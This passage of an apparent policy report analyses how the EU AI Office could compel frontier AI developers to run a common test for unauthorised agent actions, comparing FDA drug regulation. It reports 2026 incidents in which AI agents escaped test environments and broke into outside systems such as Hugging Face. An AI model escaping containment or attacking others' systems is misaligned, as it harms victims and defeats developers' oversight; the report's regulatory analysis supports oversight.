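The independence rules could make it hard to appoint experienced evaluators. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Irregular has run exercises for four of the seven developers, so appointing it would be awkward, and METR's work at OpenAI could raise similar doubts. The rule does not automatically exclude either, but a provider may object, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection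 clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. If the Commission applied the rule strictly, it would have to choose mainly among academics and firms with no recent experience inside a frontier developer.

### Models that are not on the EU market

The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, covers a company that places a model on the market "whether for payment or free of charge". Moonshot would therefore count as a provider even if it made Kimi K3's weights available in the EU for free. The Office can download those weights, so it needs Article 92 mainly for what Moonshot has not published, such as its internal tools. The Office would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing with no European assets, while Mistral, headquartered in Paris, would be much easier to fine.

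Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The later deadline makes little difference to the sample requirement, because the models that matter most came out in 2026.

The bigger gap is models that nobody in the EU can obtain. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations, so the model was not on the EU market. Article 92 would probably not have helped the Office get it, even though Anthropic was already a provider because of its other models. The EU would have depended on goodwill, as Britain did. Anthropic had previously offered an earlier Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, without any legal duty to do so.

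A developer could postpone its European launch to avoid an evaluation. Few companies would do this lightly, because they would lose sales in a market of some 450 million people. But the most worrying models may be ones that a company would hold back from the public anyway.

American law could also obstruct an evaluation. If Washington repeated June's export order while one was under way, nearly all the Commission's staff would count as foreign, and Anthropic could not lawfully give them access without a licence. The company could argue that refusing them then was not the kind of intentional offence that Article 101 should punish.

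### The first requests for information

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

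The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and must answer only when a formal decision requires it. The Commission seems to be following a similar practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and that the company may face a fine if it still does not answer. Article 101 does not distinguish between simple requests and those made by formal decision.

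Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Each company described its own practices, so the answers will not show how the models' behavior compares.

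In October the requests became more closely tied to the summer's break-ins. At the scientific panel's special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, Virkkunen said the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, the experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Such concerns could support a qualified alert, but the published accounts of the meeting don't mention one.

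Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outsiders. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found these documents insufficient and made formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Office wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

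### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers the summer's incidents. In comments relayed by Bot Mutiny, he said that the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service.

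A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should have the power to act, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power. The exemption depends on whether the testing happened before the model went on the market, not on where any damage occurs. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

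The Commission has better arguments. The exemption would not obviously protect tests of a model the company had already released, and some duties begin before release. The Commission says, for example, that a company must report a top-tier model as soon as it knows it is building one. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that sells powerful models in Europe and finds that a closely related research model attacks outsiders has learned something about the risks of its products. The Commission could ask what the company did with that knowledge without regulating the experiment.

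This dispute matters less for the sample requirement than for the possible fines. The Commission can fine OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in only if it shows that OpenAI broke a rule that applied at the time. But it needs only a good reason to investigate a systemic risk to evaluate a model that OpenAI now sells in Europe, and the break-in can be that reason even if it broke no EU rule. If Scannell is right, the Office could still test models on the market, but probably not the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in.

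The Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open in December or January. The Office can evaluate a model before proceedings open, because the implementing regulation allows it to use its investigative powers first.

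Formal proceedings may be slow. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and soon opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. OpenAI released at least two generations of models between July and November 2026. At that pace, the Commission could still be in proceedings over the summer's models long after developers had replaced them.

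## Whether the EU can make providers run a specified test

The AI Office has about forty people in its safety unit, so checking seven companies' results would be easier for it than running every test itself. The AI Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, which no British or US federal law does, but it is less clear whether the Commission can choose the test.

### A duty to evaluate, with the method left open

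Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial (red-team) testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

This duty applies to every provider in the category, even if no incident has occurred. But the Act does not specify a test, number of runs, computing limit or scoring method, and it does not define "standardised". A company could argue that a protocol is standardised if it uses the protocol the same way on all its own models. The AI Office could reply that the word means little unless different companies use the same protocol. The AI Office's reading is more natural, but no court has ruled on the question.

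The words "state of the art" could narrow providers' choice of tests over time. If most evaluators came to regard one test for unauthorised actions as the best available, a provider that ignored it would struggle to defend its own method. Evaluators are still some way from agreeing on one, since even AISI's and Anthropic's simulations differ.

Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This supports the Commission's case that OpenAI had to learn from the Hugging Face break-in, though the Act's research exemption probably covers the research model itself.

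Some internal models may be covered, however. If a company builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as on the market. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not extend to systemic-risk models. On that reading, a developer that gave its staff in Dublin a coding agent might have to evaluate the underlying model, even if no customer could buy it. A model that researchers only ran in experiments would be harder to include.

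### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter deals with Article 55.

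Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a European harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. The Commission can still find a signatory's evaluations inadequate. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the Code's effect by describing signing as a way to create this presumption.

Her main criticism is sounder. She argues that the Code identifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, the safety and security chapter requires providers to justify their criteria for accepting a level of risk but leaves them room to judge how much justification is enough.

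One of her examples shows how much a scoring rule can matter. When OpenAI tests what GPT-6 Astra can do, the model sometimes refuses a dangerous request, and OpenAI counts the refusal as a success at the task, on the assumption that the model could have done it. That is a cautious choice when measuring ability, but in a test of whether an agent will break into outside systems, a refusal would be the desired result. Two companies that scored refusals differently could report very different rates from identical runs, so the sample requirement would have to specify the scoring as well as the tasks.

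Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements. The AI Office would maintain the list, and providers would have to record what they decided and why. She thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. Her list would help explain why two companies' results differ, but naming a common test would make them comparable, which the list would not, without requiring the regulator to decide what score is safe.

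### Who has signed

Of the seven developers in the sample requirement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first 26 companies to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, and Moonshot was not on the original list of signatories.

Providers that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and will probably send other companies more requests for information.

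### Article 93 leaves out Article 55

If a provider's evaluations are poor, the obvious tool is Article 93, which lets the Commission request measures from providers. A provider can't safely ignore such a request, because the Future of Life Institute lists failure to comply with one among the grounds for a fine. In the text published by the European Commission, the article allows requests for three kinds of measure:

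- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Article 53 mainly concerns documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The clause on compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models.

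Commentators have paid little attention to this gap. Christoph describes Article 93 as a power to make providers comply with their obligations, and the Future of Life Institute describes it in similarly general terms. Neither discusses the omission of Article 55 or claims that the Commission can order a particular test. The arguments for and against such a power are therefore inferences from the Act's wording.

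The omission of Article 55 looks deliberate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that Article 91 refers to documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, so the drafters included Article 55 when they wanted to. They also gave systemic risk a separate clause with a stricter condition. Article 55 includes a duty to mitigate systemic risks, so if the Commission could demand any measure needed to comply with Article 55, it would never have to meet the stricter condition.

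One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, supports a broader reading of the Commission's powers. According to the excerpt in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, among other means, and the recital makes no exception for Article 55. But EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording and do not let them override a clearly worded article.

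Article 53(3) obliges providers to cooperate when the Commission uses its powers, so the Commission could also argue that running a test is a form of cooperation. This argument is circular, because it assumes that the Commission already has the power to demand the test.

A better argument rests on Article 53, which requires the technical documentation for a systemic-risk model to include evaluation results. If a company had no results on unauthorised actions by its agents, the Commission could call its documentation incomplete and ask for them. The company could still choose how to get them, because the Act's annex on documentation accepts public protocols and other methods.

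### Testing as a condition of staying on the market

The mitigation clause could support a request that one company run a test. Suppose the AI Office evaluated GPT-6 Astra and found that it often attacked outside systems. The Office could ask OpenAI to repeat the test on later versions and fix any that failed. OpenAI might object that measuring a risk does not reduce it, but a test is easier to describe as mitigation when it leads to fixes.

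This clause is nearly useless for imposing a requirement on every company, because the concern has to come from an Article 92 evaluation, which examines a particular model. The Office would have to test all seven companies' models first, which would already give it most of the information it wanted, and it would gain no power over companies whose models did well.

The clause on restriction and withdrawal has no such condition and is subject only to the general rule that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could restrict sales of a model for use as an agent until its provider submitted results from a named test. The provider could argue that a power to restrict sales does not include a power to order experiments, since EU institutions have only the powers the law gives them. The Commission could reply that it was only setting the condition for lifting the restriction,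 not ordering an experiment.

This is probably the most promising way to use Article 93 to get a provider to run a specified test. But a restriction has to be proportionate to the danger, so the Commission would again have a weaker case against xAI and Mistral.

Others can press the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute notes that national authorities can ask the Commission to use Article 93, and that companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. If the scientific panel issues a qualified alert, which takes a simple majority of its members, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

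The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without using Article 93. A provider facing a fine might well run the test the Commission recommended, but it would not be legally required to, because any adequate evaluation would satisfy Article 55.

### Promises that become binding

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model uses this dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate a risk, the Commission may make them binding under Article 93(3) and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

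OpenAI could, for example, promise to run the named test on every new model before release and give the AI Office the transcripts. It would then have a legal duty that the Commission might have been unable to impose. OpenAI would also be unlikely to challenge a measure it had proposed, so a court might never rule on whether testing counts as mitigation.

The Commission could seek the same promise from all seven developers. In 2012 it accepted binding commitments from Apple and four publishing groups in a single case about e-book prices, but it was investigating all five over the same conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face proceedings and have something to gain from a settlement, whereas xAI and Mistral have little reason to offer commitments.

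The Commission would need to draft such a decision carefully, because Article 93 doesn't specify when the Commission may reopen a case or what happens if a provider breaks its promise. The Commission could probably treat a broken promise as a breach of Article 93, but spelling out the consequences in the decision would be safer.

### Ways to write a rule for everyone

With a general rule, the Commission would not have to justify a separate demand to each company. The Commission could cite the break-ins at some developers as the reason for a rule that covers every developer. The times in the table are rough estimates.

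| Route | What has to happen first | Likely time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission adopts them | Months | Not binding on providers, but they guide enforcement |
| Revised Code of Practice | Drafters agree on a text and providers accept it | Several months to a year | Voluntary; other providers must show adequate alternatives |
| Harmonised standard | A standards body writes it at the Commission's request | Two years or more | Voluntary, but brings a presumption of compliance |
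| Common specifications | The request for a standard fails | Months after a refusal, longer after a missed deadline | Bring a presumption; other providers must justify an equivalent |
| Common rules | The Commission finds the Code inadequate | Several months to a year | Binding on all providers in the category |

Guidelines would be the quickest route. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the existing guidelines for general-purpose models are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. New guidelines could name a test for unauthorised actions and say that the Commission considers it the state of the art. The FDA's diabetes guidance worked in much the same way. A company could still run a different test and defend it in court, where judges would not have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

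Revising the Code would give companies more say. Under Article 56(8), as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, particularly as new standards emerge. Reviews are planned at least every two years, so the first is due by summer 2027. The original Code took almost a year to write and came out more than two months late. Adding one test should be faster, but companies that disliked the revised Code could decline to accept it.

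A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and it takes effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. By early 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Other AI standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and in 2026 their delays helped persuade lawmakers to postpone many of the rules for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

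If the standards process fails, the Commission can write common specifications itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that does not match the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. Second, there must be no published standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission then consults an advisory forum and submits its draft to a committee of representatives from the EU countries. The committee can block the draft.

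Even then, a provider could use another method if it showed that the method met its obligations to a level "at least equivalent". This works well for most products, since two different locks can be equally secure. But two equally rigorous tests can produce figures that can't be compared, so it works badly for the sample requirement. The Commission could argue that no other test is equivalent, since comparison is one purpose of a standardised protocol, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

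The Commission's most powerful option would be to adopt common rules under Article 56(9). It may do so if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A rule that named a specific test would probably be lawful, because common rules may fill in the details of an existing duty, though not create a new one, and Article 55 already obliges providers to use standardised protocols.

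But the Code was ready on time, and the AI Office and the AI Board declared it adequate on 1 August 2025, so the Commission would have to reverse that judgement. It could argue that the summer's incidents showed that the Code leaves too much to each company. A provider might reply that Article 56(9) was a one-off safeguard for 2025. The wording favours the Commission, because the deadline applies to an unfinished code but does not clearly apply to an inadequate one. But declaring the Code inadequate would undermine the companies that had relied on it, so the Commission would probably try to revise the Code first.

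### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Until this year, the original Article 56(6), quoted by the Future of Life Institute, also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not explain what effect this would have. On one reading, the Code would have become the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. The Commission could then have added a named test to the Code and extended it to Meta.

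The AI Omnibus, dated 8 July, removed this power, which was a possible way to bind every developer. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text that Parliament approved on 16 June, explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, so lawmakers saw no strict need for formal approval. Thirteen days after the date of the final law, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave lawmakers a reason to use the power.

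The Omnibus left Articles 41, 55, 56(9) and 93 unchanged, but it gave the AI Office much clearer powers over AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. When a company builds a product on its own model, the Office can now order it to take the measures needed to comply with the Act, and can impose daily penalties until it does. The new articles also make breaking a commitment punishable and list the grounds for reopening a case.

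These powers could not be used to impose the sample requirement, because an order has to enforce a rule that applies to the product. Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not take effect until December 2027 or later, and a general-purpose coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. The new articles make it harder to read a power to order tests into Article 93, because lawmakers wrote such a power explicitly for products but did not change Article 93, which covers models. This is only modest evidence of what they intended, since the Omnibus was mainly about products.

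Under the Omnibus, when a high-risk product supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Commission must have a certified body test it before it goes on sale, and the provider pays. This resembles drug regulation, but EU lawmakers did not extend the requirement to frontier models.

### Google, Meta and a model from before August 2025

Google signed the Code, so if the Commission asked it to run the named test today, Google could reply that it was following a code the Commission had found adequate. The Commission could still argue that Google's evaluations fell short of the state of the art, but it has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code. If a revised Code included the test, Google would have to run it or depart from the Code and defend another method.

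Meta cannot give that reply, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission could tell Meta that results from the named test would be sufficient evidence on unauthorised actions. Meta could offer different evidence, but it would risk a long argument and perhaps a fine. Until the Code changes, the Commission may therefore find it easier to press Meta than Google for a particular test, although common rules would bind both equally.

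Moonshot's duties depend on whether Kimi K3 counts as a systemic-risk model. If it doesn't, Article 55 does not apply, and Moonshot's main duties for an open-source model would be to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it does, Moonshot must evaluate the model under Article 55 and appoint an EU representative under Article 54. Article 93 expressly lets the Commission enforce Article 54. The Commission could then send its demands to the representative, who could not make Moonshot's engineers in Beijing run a test.

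The August 2027 deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 is almost eight months away. Until then, a provider that has not evaluated such a model under Article 55 is not in breach. A revised Code or common rules would not change this, because both only specify how to meet the duties in the Act.

The extra time applies to each model separately, and only if the model was on the EU market by 2 August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, qualifies if it was available in the EU by then, but xAI's later models do not. GPT-5 does not qualify because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.

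A company might claim the extension for a newer release by arguing that it is only an update of an older model. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI systems lose their extra time if the provider significantly changes their design. Lawmakers added no such rule for general-purpose models, so the Commission may have to argue over which releases count as new until the extension ends in August 2027.

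## Why drug regulators have more leverage, and whether it would transfer

A drug company can't sell a new drug while it disputes the FDA's view of the evidence, but an AI developer can usually keep selling its model during a dispute. Drug companies could have contested the FDA's diabetes guidance, which wasn't legally binding, but they ran the trials. The European Commission, by contrast, could argue with developers for months over whether the AI Act lets it choose their tests.

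### Where the leverage comes from

The FDA's main advantage is that selling a new drug without its approval is illegal. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls this control over market entry the agency's "big stick". The paper finds only scattered equivalents in AI, such as the certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data.

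Requiring approval before release would put less pressure on an AI developer than on a drug company in one respect. A new drug earns nothing until the FDA approves it, but a developer can keep selling its old model while the new one waits. The developer could still lose customers to a rival's newer model. If a company with $5 billion in annual revenue lost a quarter of its sales during the wait, it would lose about $3.4 million a day, more than three times the daily penalty in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

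A drug company also bears the burden of proof, so it gains nothing by not looking for problems. The EU comes closest to the drug rule because it requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and document the results, but the Commission still has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine.

Because every applicant must submit its trial results, the FDA can also see patterns across companies that no single company can see. It analyzes the data itself and sometimes disagrees with the company's analysis. The EU AI Office can demand comparable information from every provider. AISI and CAISI see what each developer agrees to show them, which may differ between developers.

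Finally, the FDA can withdraw a drug company's permission to sell, and the company will need FDA approval again for its next product. AI Now considers the threat to future approvals a powerful deterrent. The FDA can also ban individuals from the industry for misconduct and have border officials detain imports that only appear to break the law. AI developers release models so often that they would need approval several times a year from a regulator that controlled releases, which would give it similar leverage. Without that control, frequent releases favour the developer, since AISI keeps needing access to new models that the developer can release without its approval.

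AI Now warns that the FDA is much weaker once a drug is on sale. The asthma trials are a partial exception, but the companies that ran them knew they could lose the right to sell if they refused. The Commission can make a similar threat, to restrict or withdraw a model, although it must justify each restriction. The US government briefly had similar leverage through the export licence requirement it imposed on Anthropic in June, but CAISI did not control that requirement.

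Doctors and insurers also put pressure on drug companies, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an FDA-approved drug. AI Now finds few customers or suppliers with a comparable role in AI. Large cloud companies could refuse to host a model, but several also develop or invest in frontier models.

### One company's results as grounds for testing another

Suppose OpenAI tells a regulator in confidence that its agents have found a new way to attack outside systems, and the regulator wants to know whether xAI's agents do the same. Would the law let the regulator use OpenAI's results to justify ordering xAI to run a test? This question hardly arose in 2026 because the companies made most of their incidents public, but the next warning sign may first appear in unpublished data.

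The leading American cases concern a regulator that uses one company's data to help a competitor. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that pesticide makers had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed that the agency would not use such data for a rival's application without permission. The Court held that breaking this guarantee could amount to taking private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Companies had no claim over data they had submitted when no such guarantee was in force.

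The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same reasoning to the FDA in *Tri-bio Laboratories, Inc. v. United States of America* (1987). Tri-Bio wanted to sell a copy of Schering's drug for protecting day-old chicks against bacteria. It cited Schering's trials instead of running its own. The FDA rejected the application because a 1971 FDA regulation barred the agency from considering another company's data without written permission. The court upheld the rejection, even though the FDA's own tests had by then found the copy safe and effective.

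Both decisions depended on what the government had promised when the company handed over its data. In both, the rival also stood to save the cost of testing. An order to xAI would instead make xAI pay for a new test, and OpenAI would keep whatever advantage its research had given it. OpenAI would therefore have a weaker claim to compensation, though neither case settles the point. For drugs, Congress has expressly allowed the FDA to rely on information about related products when it orders a trial.

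Explaining the order to xAI could be harder than issuing it, because federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2024) describes how a regulator may be sued for revealing very little. The FDA had rejected Vanda's proposals for how fast two of its drugs should dissolve and suggested other figures, which Vanda adopted. Vanda alleges that the FDA later suggested the same figures to companies making generic copies, and that it revealed manufacturing secrets merely by asking those companies about impurities and crystal size. In January 2024 a court let Vanda's claim for compensation proceed, but doubted that the company could own a specification the FDA had devised.

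An AI regulator could face a similar claim if it asked xAI about one unusual escape route soon after OpenAI had reported that route in confidence. The regulator would be safer writing its own test for a broader kind of behaviour and giving only general reasons for it. The FDA did this when it required heart-safety trials of new diabetes drugs, citing signals seen with "some medications" without naming them.

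Congress could remove much of the doubt. The Congressional Research Service points out that lawmakers can avoid paying compensation by specifying in advance how much confidentiality companies should expect. A law on frontier AI could let the regulator use one developer's results to decide what to require of the others, while forbidding it to share those results with them.

The three AI bodies work under different terms.

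- **EU AI Office.** Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but it also tells the Commission to handle information in a way that protects investigations. EU competition law offers a likely guide to how far this goes. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but could open a new inquiry to check what it had happened to learn. On that principle, OpenAI's data could prompt an investigation of xAI, and the Office would then have to collect its own evidence.
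- **AISI.** English law generally stops someone who receives information in confidence from using it for another purpose without permission. The published memoranda with developers are too broad to show what permission they have given. AISI could still use the general lesson to design a test, and ask other developers to take part.
- **CAISI.** Its agreements are also unpublished. The House Science Committee's bill would stop governments from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. The bar seems to protect only the company that shared the information, so OpenAI's results might support a demand on Google but not one on OpenAI.

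Some secrecy may not be worth keeping. When the FDA began publishing letters explaining why it had rejected drugs, the law firm Covington complained in a petition that the letters gave competitors a "roadmap" for avoiding the same mistakes. The blogger learninghealthadam replies in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* that the petition shows how useful the letters are. If an AI developer discovers what makes its agents attack outsiders, the public has an interest in rival developers finding out too.

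### Proposals for approving AI models

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the literature and interviews with 20 experts. It compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and concludes that the models are at least as complex and more novel, and that their risks could be just as severe. It recommends that developers get approval before putting a model on the market, with outside audits as part of the process. It also recommends giving regulators strong powers to "require evidence generation" from developers. Such powers would support the sample requirement even for a model that a regulator had already approved.

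*Certified Safe* (2024) offers a more detailed scheme, which it bases mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs.

1. A developer planning to train a model above a set amount of computing gets permission first. It describes the model, its expected abilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
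3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator allows its release on stated conditions, which continue to apply afterwards.

The proposal argues that the industry suits such a scheme because few companies can afford to train frontier models, and those that can build them in much the same way. But since each developer would plan its own experiments, the results for two approved models might not be comparable. To meet the sample requirement, the regulator would have to specify at least one experiment that every developer must run.

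Requiring permission before training would also cover models that a company never means to sell. Drug law similarly requires clearance before a company gives an experimental drug to people. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face at the equivalent stage. The closest parallel might therefore be a rule that developers need clearance before they give a powerful agent hacking tools, even for a test. This rule would be difficult to enforce, because a model running in a company's own data centre is much easier to hide than a drug on sale in pharmacies. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the five main challenges for its scheme.

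AI developers have asked for something like this. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to take the licence away. He proposed specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. He also called for independent audits, in testimony quoted by AI Now.

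AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, and doubts that drug-style approval suits general-purpose models. A regulator can ask whether an asthma drug works and what harm it does to people with asthma. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so it is harder to say what evidence would show the model is safe. AI Now thinks approval fits finished products better, and that the rules used to contain risks across the financial system might be a better guide for the underlying models. This is a serious objection to certifying a whole model as safe, but a weaker objection to a compulsory test for one behaviour that several companies' models have already shown.

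Other critics oppose AI licensing altogether. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, also quoted by AI Now, call it a "recipe for technological stagnation".

### Models that change and tests that are not ready

A drug stays the same after approval, but developers update their models often and connect them to new tools. A company could pass a test in March and sell something quite different in June. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes repeating evaluations throughout a model's life and requiring developers to document the changes they expect to make. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can approve a company's plan for future changes in advance.

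It is hard to decide when small changes add up to a new product. Makers of many medical devices can skip full approval by showing that a device resembles one already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research showing that, over several generations, such devices can become very different from the original. An AI regulator could avoid some of this problem by requiring a new test after a fixed period, or whenever a model gained a new ability to act on outside systems.

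A second problem is that many AI tests are immature. Some supporters of approval reply that drug regulation did not wait for perfect methods. In 1937, an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It did not require evidence that drugs work until 1962. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

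This history supports requiring tests early, but the comparison with AI isn't exact. A laboratory found the poison soon after the deaths, so the company could have found it before anyone died. In contrast, some of the tests that an AI regulator would want do not exist yet. The simulations that AISI and Anthropic have built are at least a start on testing for unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's recent proposal for a federal law includes evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and testing as a condition of government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal reads as a list of duties, although the steps have to happen in order and the most important ones depend on groundwork OpenAI does not mention. For the same reason, *Certified Safe* makes better evaluation methods one of its three urgent recommendations.

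### Where to set the pass mark

A regulator with a reliable test must still decide what result is good enough. For diabetes drugs, the FDA could set its limit as a ratio of heart risk with the drug to heart risk without it, and could weigh that risk against the benefit to the same patients. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim may get no benefit from the agent, so it is harder to call any rate of break-ins acceptable.

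The choice of limit also decides how large the test must be. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model takes unauthorised action in fewer than a share *r* of runs, and the model completes all *n* runs cleanly. If the runs are independent, the test is large enough when:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 299 runs without a failure for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Testing one model from each of the seven developers against the 1% limit would take at least 2,093 runs, about 17 times as many as AISI did in July, and more if the regulator allowed some failures.

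Evaluators design these tests to tempt the model, so passing would not mean that fewer than 1% of real tasks end in a break-in. The rate might be far lower in ordinary work, or higher in situations nobody thought to test.

*Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of release requirements as another main obstacle, and urges policymakers to start now. The sample requirement avoids this problem because developers only have to report their results, which regulators could later use to choose a sensible limit. However, a developer could meet its obligation with a terrible score.

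### Open weights and foreign developers

The FDA can order an unsafe drug off the market, but no regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator would therefore have to approve the model before the developer publishes the weights. In July 2026 Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3 through its own service 11 days before it released the weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A regulator with a test ready could have used those 11 days to decide whether to approve the release, but only if Moonshot had been required to wait for the result.

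*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for deciding when a developer may safely publish an advanced model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on safeguards before release because monitoring misuse afterwards is hard.

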